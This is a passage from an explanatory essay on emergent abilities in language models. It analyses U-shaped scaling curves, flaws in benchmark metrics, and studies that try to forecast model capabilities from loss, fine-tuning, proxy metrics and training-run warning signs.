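Some later definitions are written in a way that excludes vanishing abilities. Du and colleagues require the score to rise as loss falls below the threshold, and Hu and colleagues use a baseline that can't decline with model size. Caballero and colleagues require only a break in the curve, which can reverse the slope, so an ability that improved and then vanished would qualify.

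The BIG-bench scores handle a U badly. Both the linearity and breakthroughness formulas take their sign from whether the best model is larger or smaller than the worst one, and in a U-shaped curve the best model can be at either end:

| Scores, from smallest to largest model | Linearity | Breakthroughness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.3, 0.2, 0.4, 0.71 | +1.84 | +1.96 |
| 0.71, 0.3, 0.2, 0.4, 0.70 | −1.84 | −2.00 |

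The curves are nearly identical. On a test of 300 questions, they would differ by only three answers at each end. Of the six PaLM curves labelled U-shaped, four get negative breakthroughness scores and two get positive ones. Someone searching BIG-bench for high breakthroughness would miss the four with negative scores, however steeply performance recovered.

It would be clearer to treat a U-shaped scaling curve as two claims, a fall in performance and a recovery, each with its own range of model sizes. On NeQA, the fall would cover PaLM from 8 to 62 billion parameters and the recovery from 62 to 540 billion. If both were called "emergence" with no direction given, readers could not tell whether the larger model is better or worse.

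### Opposite trends hidden in a flat average

An average score that stays flat and then jumps as models grow could hide a U-shaped trend on the hard questions. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, propose that performance on hard questions falls and then rises, while performance on easy ones rises, falls and rises again. Suppose four models of increasing size score 40%, 50%, 40% and 60% on the easy half of a test, and 20%, 10%, 20% and 40% on the hard half. Their averages are 30%, 30%, 30% and 50%, which looks like a plateau followed by a jump.

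"U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" tested 56 models on MMLU and five BIG-bench tasks. It scored each question as −(1 − p)², where p is the correct option's share of the total probability the model gives to the listed options. It located the jump in accuracy by eye, at about 3.2 × 10²² FLOPs for MMLU, and sorted the questions into ten difficulty groups by the average score of the models below that point. On MMLU, arithmetic and questions in Persian, scores on the easiest group rose, fell and then rose again with scale, while scores on the hardest group fell and then rose. The groups in between shifted gradually from the first pattern to the second.

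This ranking may partly create the pattern, because the small models' scores both determine which questions count as hard and form the left side of the curves. Suppose the smallest models guess evenly among four options, medium-sized ones favour option C, and larger ones guess evenly again. Questions with the answer C would count as easy and the rest as hard, even though all were equally difficult. As models grew, scores would rise and then fall on the "easy" questions and fall and then rise on the "hard" ones, while the overall average stayed at 25%.

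Some of the examples make this worry more serious. The easiest MMLU group includes a question about roughly how many Americans favoured the Social Security Act in 1935, which few people would find easy. Ranking the questions with half of the small models and plotting the results of the other half would be a better test, though it would not remove the effect of a tendency that all the small models share.

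The same procedure produced no such opposing curves on three tasks where performance improves steadily, which is some evidence that the curves are not purely an artefact. But shared habits also have less influence on the answers of models that aren't guessing, which could explain the difference.

The pattern depends on the metric as well. With plain accuracy, the hard groups fell and then mostly stayed near zero, with no clear U. Without rescaling the probabilities to the listed options, no group declined at all on arithmetic or the Persian questions. Wu and Lo argue that the rescaling is needed to tell guessing from being misled, which is reasonable, but the U is then a claim about the balance between the options and not about accuracy. (An appendix also describes the pattern the other way round for two of the six tasks, with the U on the easy questions.)

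### The forecasting test

Wu and Lo used these trends for a forecasting method called Slice-and-Sandwich. It has four steps:

1. Divide the questions into easy, medium and hard groups.
2. Using only models below the jump, fit a fifth-degree polynomial to the easy group's scores and a quadratic to the hard group's.
3. Extend both curves to larger models and average them.
4. Convert the result to accuracy with a straight line, also fitted to the small models.

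On MMLU, Slice-and-Sandwich predicted the rise in accuracy, while an S-shaped curve fitted to the small models' overall accuracy missed it. On arithmetic, the S-shaped curve did reasonably well but missed the acceleration. On a BIG-bench task about analogies, accuracy fell slightly before it jumped. The S-shaped curve predicted a flat line there, and Slice-and-Sandwich predicted the rise but somewhat overestimated it.

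The result is promising because the fits used no model from beyond the jump. But the researchers chose the cutoff knowing where the jump was, which a real forecaster would not know. They also chose the polynomials knowing that both groups improve afterwards. A quadratic fitted to scores that fall and level off will eventually turn upward, however the next models score.

The forecast depended on the polynomial degrees and the compute cutoff. It was poor with polynomials of degree 7 for the easy group, or of degree 4 or 6 for the hard group. It was also poor with the original polynomials when the MMLU cutoff was lowered to about 2 × 10²² FLOPs.

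### Fewer successful runs, and decline during training

Average accuracy can also dip with scale because fewer training runs succeed. This happened in the counting task that Zhao and colleagues repeated with hundreds of seeds. As they made four-layer models wider, average accuracy fell and then rose. Among the successful runs, which they defined here as those above 50% accuracy, the average rose throughout.

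For example, suppose 80% of runs succeed at the smallest of three widths, 50% at the middle one and 90% at the largest. If successful runs average 60%, 70% and 90% at those widths and failed runs score zero, the overall average falls from 48% to 35% and then rises to 81%, even though successful runs improve with each increase in width. PaLM had only one run at each size, so a dip in its scores could also come from an unlucky run at the medium size.

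Abilities can also decline while a single model trains. In *Emergent Inabilities?*, Michaelov and Bergen (2023) tested eight Pythia models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points in training. They used ten tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize and two multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA. As training progressed, accuracy clearly fell on Hindsight Neglect, Memo Trap, Pattern Match Suppression and both versions of TruthfulQA, and it fell more in larger models. On three other tasks, accuracy appeared to decline only in the largest one or two models. On one of these, Resisting Correction, the 12-billion-parameter model had been among the best before its accuracy dropped.

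Gopher's TruthfulQA scores, by contrast, were among the clearest examples of an ability that is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. The decline in Pythia complicates definitions based on pretraining loss, because it shows that a model can lose an ability as its general predictions improve.

### Small models that beat large ones in 2026

More recent work looks for declines on ordinary benchmarks rather than on tasks designed to produce them. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, tested 31 models on 1,485 problems from five benchmarks. On 115 of them (7.7%), models with up to 10 billion parameters did better on average than those with at least 70 billion. The mean gap on these problems was 28.4 percentage points.

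Hakim's explanation is that large models write too much and talk themselves into errors. To test this, Hakim gave the 115 problems to three small and four large models, with and without an instruction to keep the answer short:

| Prompt | Small models | Large models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.4% | 40.2% | 44.2 points |
| Short answer | 81.3% | 66.5% | 14.8 points |

The median length of the large models' answers fell from 197 tokens to 78. The large models overtook the small ones on the maths problems and the MMLU science questions, but the gap on BoolQ grew from 23.5 to 24.3 points.

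Answer length probably plays some part, but the experiment exaggerates its effect. Hakim selected problems on which large models had done badly, and some gaps between small and large models would arise by luck. If 20 small and 6 large models each had an independent 80% chance of solving a problem, the gap between their averages would have a standard deviation of about 19 points. When problems are chosen because the gap favours small models, almost any change to the prompt would tend to shrink that gap. The study did not test a reworded prompt with no length limit, which would have helped to measure this effect.

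Two of the four "large" models in the experiment also fell below the study's cutoff, with 32 and 67 billion parameters. Hakim calls the reduction in the gap an upper bound because these four models started with a bigger gap.

Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Scale*, are more careful about selection. They compared smaller and larger models from the same family, using 19 models that read both images and text, on categories of questions from eight benchmarks. In 375 of 10,434 comparisons, the smaller model was ahead by at least five questions. Of those 375 cases, 133 had p-values below 0.05 in significance tests that they treat as exploratory. If the paired models were equally good, chance alone could produce up to about 520 such p-values in 10,434 comparisons, so 133 is not strong evidence that the smaller models were better.

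The extreme cases are more convincing. On detecting forged images, a 2-billion-parameter model got 30 questions right that a 30-billion-parameter model from the same family got wrong, and the reverse never happened. If each model were equally likely to be the correct one when only one was right, the probability of this result would be about one in a billion. The larger model is a mixture of experts that uses only 3 billion parameters at a time, so it is less clear how much larger it effectively is. But an ordinary 4-billion-parameter model also beat a 32-billion-parameter one by 22 points on jigsaw puzzles.

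Saxena and colleagues found 13 categories in which larger models sometimes scored lower than smaller ones in at least three of the four model families, so a quirk of one family can't explain the pattern. In 87% of the affected curves, accuracy both rose and fell as model size increased, rather than falling steadily. Two model sizes are therefore not enough to distinguish a lasting decline from a dip.

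## Whether the ability could have been forecast

Someone who calls an ability unpredictable may mean that nobody predicted it or that nobody could have. One accurate forecast from data that existed at the time disproves the second claim, even if someone makes the forecast years later. A forecast made that late doesn't affect the first claim, which is about what people wrote down beforehand.

An ability that nobody forecast may still have been predictable. When OpenAI published loss figures for 13 of its models in November 2026, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, responded that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss (quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). He may well be right, but OpenAI had kept these measurements internal, so outsiders couldn't have made a forecast in those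 units. The lack of such forecasts is therefore weak evidence that they were impossible.

### Testing a rule on hidden models

To test the second claim, researchers have to choose in advance a forecasting rule and the information it may use, hide the largest models' results, apply the rule to the rest, and measure its error on the hidden results. A small error means the ability was forecastable from that information, but a large one means only that this rule failed, and another might do better. So in practice, calling an ability "unpredictable" can mean only that the rules people have tried did not work.

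The error also needs to be compared with a baseline. Suppose a rule predicts the largest model's scores on ten tasks with an average error of 3 points. That is a good result if the scores rose by 30 points from the next-largest model, but a poor one if they rose by 2, because predicting no change would then have been more accurate.

A forecasting rule shows skill only if it can tell tasks where performance will jump from tasks where it will stay flat. Wei and colleagues' two judges labelled 67 BIG-bench tasks emergent and 45 flat. Smaller models did no better than guessing on either group. Predicting a rise on all 112 tasks would have caught every jump, but it would also have produced 45 false alarms.

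### Filling gaps in 56,000 BIG-bench results

In the largest study of this kind, *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023) collected 56,143 BIG-bench results from 51 models in six families. They trained programs to predict each score from the model family, the number of parameters, the task, and the number of solved examples in the prompt.

A small neural network predicted, with an R² above 95%, a random selection of results that had been hidden from it. R² is the share of the variation in scores that the predictions account for, so perfect predictions get 100% and always predicting the average gets 0%. The typical error (root mean square) was under 5 points out of 100. R² was 94% on tasks that Wei and colleagues had labelled emergent and 95% on the others.

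This is weaker evidence that emergent abilities are predictable than it appears, because hiding results at random makes the problem easy. To predict a model's score with two solved examples in the prompt, the network could often use the same model's scores on the same task with one and three examples.

A high R² and a low root mean square error can hide a missed jump. Suppose 100 scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, and a forecaster gets 99 of them exactly right but misses the last by 50 points. The squared errors add up to 2,500 and the total variation is 62,500, so R² is 96% and the root mean square error is 5 points.

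Ye and colleagues then made the problem harder in stages, for example by hiding all of a model family's results on a task, and accuracy fell as they did so. In the hardest version, they hid a whole set of tasks for whole model families, and R² fell to 86%. The unexplained share rose from 5% to 14%, which would raise a typical error from 5 points to about 8 if the scores were as spread out as before. Even then, the network still had other families' results on the hidden tasks.

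Modified arithmetic was one of the five most predictable tasks, even though it has a high breakthroughness score and is on Wei and colleagues' list of emergent tasks. This was probably because the network's training data included the same jump in other models or with other numbers of solved examples. Larger models were harder to predict than smaller ones. The researchers looked at the five least predictable tasks by hand and found their curves surprising, but left it to future work to explain what those tasks have in common. When they hid a model family's results on a task, the network often predicted scores that were too high, and in several cases predicted a jump that never happened.

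They also excluded tasks on which every model scored zero, which requires already having the largest models' results. They mostly tested interpolation, so every model family and task in the hidden results also appeared in the training data. The method could save a developer with a finished model from running every test. Its success is much weaker evidence that anyone could have forecast the results before training the model.

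### Fine-tuning small models

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell and colleagues (2024) tried to use small models to forecast the abilities of models trained with more compute. They fine-tuned the small models, which here means training them further on examples of a single task. A model that can only guess when its prompt contains a few solved examples may do better after fine-tuning on thousands of them. Fine-tuning therefore lets the ability appear in weaker models, and the more examples are used, the weaker those models can be. The researchers varied the amount of fine-tuning data, fitted a formula to this shift, and extrapolated back to estimate when the ability would appear with only an ordinary prompt.

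For example, suppose scores rise above chance at a pretraining loss of 2.50 after fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, at 2.40 after 1,000 and at 2.30 after 100. Each tenfold cut in examples lowers the required loss by 0.10, so a model with ten examples in its prompt should need a loss of about 2.20. If the best existing model has a loss of 2.28, this is a forecast about a model that nobody has trained yet.

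The forecasts worked up to four times the compute in advance, which is useful but smaller than most of the compute gaps behind the published jumps. In four of the six model families that Wei and colleagues discuss, the largest model used more than eight times the training compute of the next largest. A fourfold forecast from GPT-3's 13-billion-parameter model would have reached a model of about 51 billion parameters trained on the same amount of text, much smaller than the one that scored 80% on addition.

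Snell and colleagues warn that their formula may not transfer to other architectures, or to models trained by other methods, because these may have different abilities at the same loss. They also expect fine-tuning to be less effective on tasks that combine many skills, such as those given to AI agents. And they don't know why the method works. Fine-tuning might speed up a change inside the model, or it might only bring out an ability the model already has. In the second case, whether the small model lacked the ability depends on whether fine-tuning counts as a fair test of it.

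### Eighteen tasks out of 46

An extrapolation is only as good as the curve it assumes. Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to see how often scores follow a simple function of loss:

score = a × exp(c × loss) + b

If a is −5, c is 1 and b is 100, losses of 2.6, 2.4 and 2.2 give scores of 33%, 45% and 55%. A forecaster who fitted the formula to those three points would predict 63% at a loss of 2.0.

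They found smooth, predictable improvement on 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, and sorted the other 28 into five categories. These invented scores, in per cent, illustrate all six. The models are in order of falling loss, at equal steps in exp(c × loss):

| Category | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 30 | 35 | 40 | 45 | 50 |
| Inverse | 50 | 45 | 40 | 35 | 30 |
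| Nonmonotonic | 30 | 40 | 45 | 38 | 32 |
| Noisy | 30 | 42 | 33 | 48 | 41 |
| Trendless | 31 | 29 | 30 | 32 | 29 |
| Breakthrough | 25 | 25 | 26 | 45 | 70 |

The remaining 61% of tasks covers all five irregular categories, and breakthrough is only one of them, so 61% is not the share of tasks with emergent abilities. It is also not the share that nobody could forecast. In the inverse row, a straight line through the first three scores predicts the last two exactly, and in the trendless row "about 30%" is a good forecast. The trend in the first three models is badly misleading only in the nonmonotonic and breakthrough rows.

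The 39% may also overstate what a forecaster could have done, because the researchers classified each task after seeing all the models' results. Someone who had seen only the first three scores in the breakthrough row would probably call the task trendless. A task's category can also differ between studies, as with CommonsenseQA, which was nonmonotonic in one study and smooth in another.

The more accurate forecasts by Krajewski and colleagues don't contradict this, because they fitted only runs that already scored above chance and so left out the flat part of a breakthrough curve.

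### Learned predictors and proxy metrics

Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a neural network to learn these varied shapes from 144 training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters. The network takes a model's accuracy during the first 20% of a run, together with the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 individual tokens, and predicts accuracy for the rest of the run. The separate token probabilities preserve changes on a few tokens that an average loss would hide.

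Across 66 tasks, the predictor's average error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for a logistic curve, even though the researchers gave the logistic curve the true future loss. The predictor also gives a range for each forecast, and ranges meant to contain 80% of results contained 77.6%. The logistic curve's error was about four times as high on unfamiliar model families as on new runs of familiar models.

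On MMLU, the predictor's error was 2.0 points, but always predicting the average accuracy from the training data gave an error of only 3.9. The scores can't have varied much, so the result is weak evidence of whether the predictor would forecast a sudden jump in accuracy.

The largest model in these tests, from the Pythia suite, had 12 billion parameters. It took about as much training compute as the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 from 2020, and less than a hundredth of what PaLM took in 2022. The developer also has to complete a fifth of the training run before getting a forecast.

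Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, look for signs of progress in models that can't yet solve a task. They give a model an expert's written solution and measure how well it predicts each token. One measure is how often the expert's token is among the model's top five choices. A model that would never find the crucial step alone may still give it a high probability when given the earlier steps.

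They combined 80 such measures to rank 18 reasoning models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, on six hard tests in maths, science, programming and professional knowledge. On tests they had not used to choose the combination, the average rank correlation with the models' real scores was 0.81, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. Ranking the models by their loss on web text gave a correlation of only 0.36.

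A method can rank models correctly without predicting whether the best one will score 5% or 80%, so a good ranking is not enough to forecast emergence. Forecasts of accuracy during training are closer to what a developer needs. One set of these forecasts, made from early checkpoints, extrapolated over an 18-fold increase in compute with about half the error of other methods. That increase is larger than the 14-fold gap between GPT-3's two largest models, but it came from training one model for longer, not from training a larger one.

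The largest of the 18 models has 70 billion parameters, nearly six times as many as the largest Pythia model but far fewer than PaLM's 540 billion. The method's main limitation is that someone has to supply the solutions. The researchers got theirs from three strong open models and suggest using human experts for tasks that current models can't do, but experts can't supply solutions to unsolved problems.

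### Forecasts for individual training runs

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (July 2026) comes closest to treating emergence as a forecasting problem with a proper scoring system. Its first half develops the method on 466 training runs of small networks rather than language models. These networks show grokking, in which a model memorises its training examples and only much later starts to do well on new ones.

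For language models, *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* uses two-layer transformers trained on an artificial language. The ability is continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, and the warning sign is an attention head starting to attend to the previous token. Thirty runs differed only in their random seeds. Models in another 15 runs could not learn the ability because their training text contained no repetition or they had only one layer.

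The warning sign appeared a median of 975 steps before the ability, a lead of about 15% of training. The 30 runs showed the sign in almost exactly the order in which they gained the ability, and it gave no false alarms in the 15 blocked runs. A rule using training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps' warning, so it mostly detected the change as it happened.

In all 15 runs held back for testing, the model gained the ability within the forecast interval, which was 300 steps wide. This result is less dramatic because all 30 runs gained the ability between steps 5,650 and 7,400, so a single interval of 1,750 steps would have covered them without using any warning sign. Narrowing the interval to 300 steps is still a real gain in precision.

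The author then froze the rule and tried it on new runs. It was right in 10 out of 10 with a wider model and 9 out of 10 with a different artificial language. Two further experiments broke it:

- In a language where attending to the previous token was useful for another reason, the warning sign appeared in all ten runs that couldn't learn the ability. Requiring an early change in the model's behaviour at the same time removed these false alarms.
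- Halving the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, made the gap between the warning sign and the ability 2.27 times as long. The author replaced the fixed gap with a proportion, so a warning at step 5,000 now gives a forecast of about step 5,950. Intervals around this proportion were right in all five runs at another learning rate.

This is good evidence that there can be advance warning of sudden abilities, but the study's setting is very different from frontier model training. The study covers one ability, and researchers already knew what comes before it. Nobody knows a comparable sign for most abilities that worry people. A frontier developer also typically trains each model only once and has no runs in which the ability is impossible, so it couldn't measure the false-alarm rate.

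### A break in the trend of loss

People who claim that an ability was surprising usually also claim that loss was predictable. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes that developers use loss as a shared measure of progress. Its figures on OpenAI's record since GPT-3.5 show how the claim about loss can fail too.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed pretraining losses for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. All the losses were measured on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. Plotted against release date, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Extending the slower line to November 2026 gives a fall of less than 0.02 since February, while the faster line gives 0.12. A forecast from the slower line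 would therefore have been about 0.10 too high, more than four years of decline at the earlier rate.

The slower line is a rough summary. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that loss then changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. Most of the early decline was therefore one drop followed by a plateau. The measurements could also account for some of the pattern, since the test sample was small and OpenAI changed tokenizers after GPT-4.

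None of this refutes scaling laws, which predict loss from model size, data and compute, not from the date (Weng, *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, 2026). OpenAI's plot doesn't show compute, and in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) would like to see the same figures plotted against training FLOPs. Without the compute data, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the acceleration came from larger training runs.

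A scaling law also holds only for a fixed method. Suppose a developer's law predicts that ten times the compute will reduce loss from 3.0 to 2.5. Then someone finds a method that reaches the same loss with a tenth of the compute. The next model reaches 2.5 with the original amount of compute, where the law predicted 3.0. The law was right about the old method, but it couldn't be used to predict when a better one would arrive.

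Changes in method can be this large. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of model designs and datasets from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOPs, better data improved efficiency by a factor of 12.0 and better model designs by a factor of 3.7, measured by scores on fairly easy benchmarks. If the two gains multiply, the 2019 methods would need about 4.4 × 10²⁰ FLOPs to match what the 2025 methods achieve with 10¹⁹. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* reports that the company matched an open model, DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, with about one-fiftieth of the compute.

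Small experiments may not reveal how much a new method will help at larger scales. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a mixture-of-experts design improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOPs but by a factor of 4 at 10²⁵.

The 2026 break might have been less surprising to someone who knew the developer's methods. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research at once and caught up on compute. If so, someone who knew about the backlog could have expected a steep fall in loss, even if extrapolating from earlier losses would not have predicted it.

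### Predictable loss does not give predictable ability

Even a correct forecast of loss can miss a large change in ability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) states more generally that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining but doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that follows.

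Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress on three measures sped up around the time reasoning models arrived. A fourth measure, which gave models only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, followed a single straight line throughout. A forecaster applying the same rule to the same models could therefore have been badly wrong on one measure and right on another.

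Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss broke its trend while two broad capability indexes stayed on theirs. This reverses the pattern that Ganguli and colleagues described. METR tentatively suggests that the gap arises because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens.

### Why a verdict can expire

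Whether an ability was predictable depends on who was forecasting it and when. OpenAI's staff could see the company's loss figures years before anyone else, so they might have been able to predict an ability that outsiders could not.

Whether an ability counts as unpredictable also depends on the data and methods available at the time. Straight lines through the smaller GPT-3 models' scores gave poor forecasts of three-digit addition, but by 2024 researchers who pooled many model families could often forecast similar arithmetic tasks from weak models alone. This doesn't prove that anyone could have done so in 2020, when most of those models didn't exist.

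A forecasting rule that has worked can also stop working, as the rule of a fixed 975-step gap did when the learning rate changed. A useful judgment about whether an ability could have been forecast would therefore state the rule, the data it used, the size of the error and the date, for example: "In 2022, a straight line through the scores of the smaller Gopher models missed the largest model's MMLU score by 25.5 points."

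Forecasts need the same precision. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. This partly addresses Yudkowsky's complaint, because it specifies a loss in advance. But the forecast doesn't specify a task or a score, so nobody will be able to tell whether it was right.
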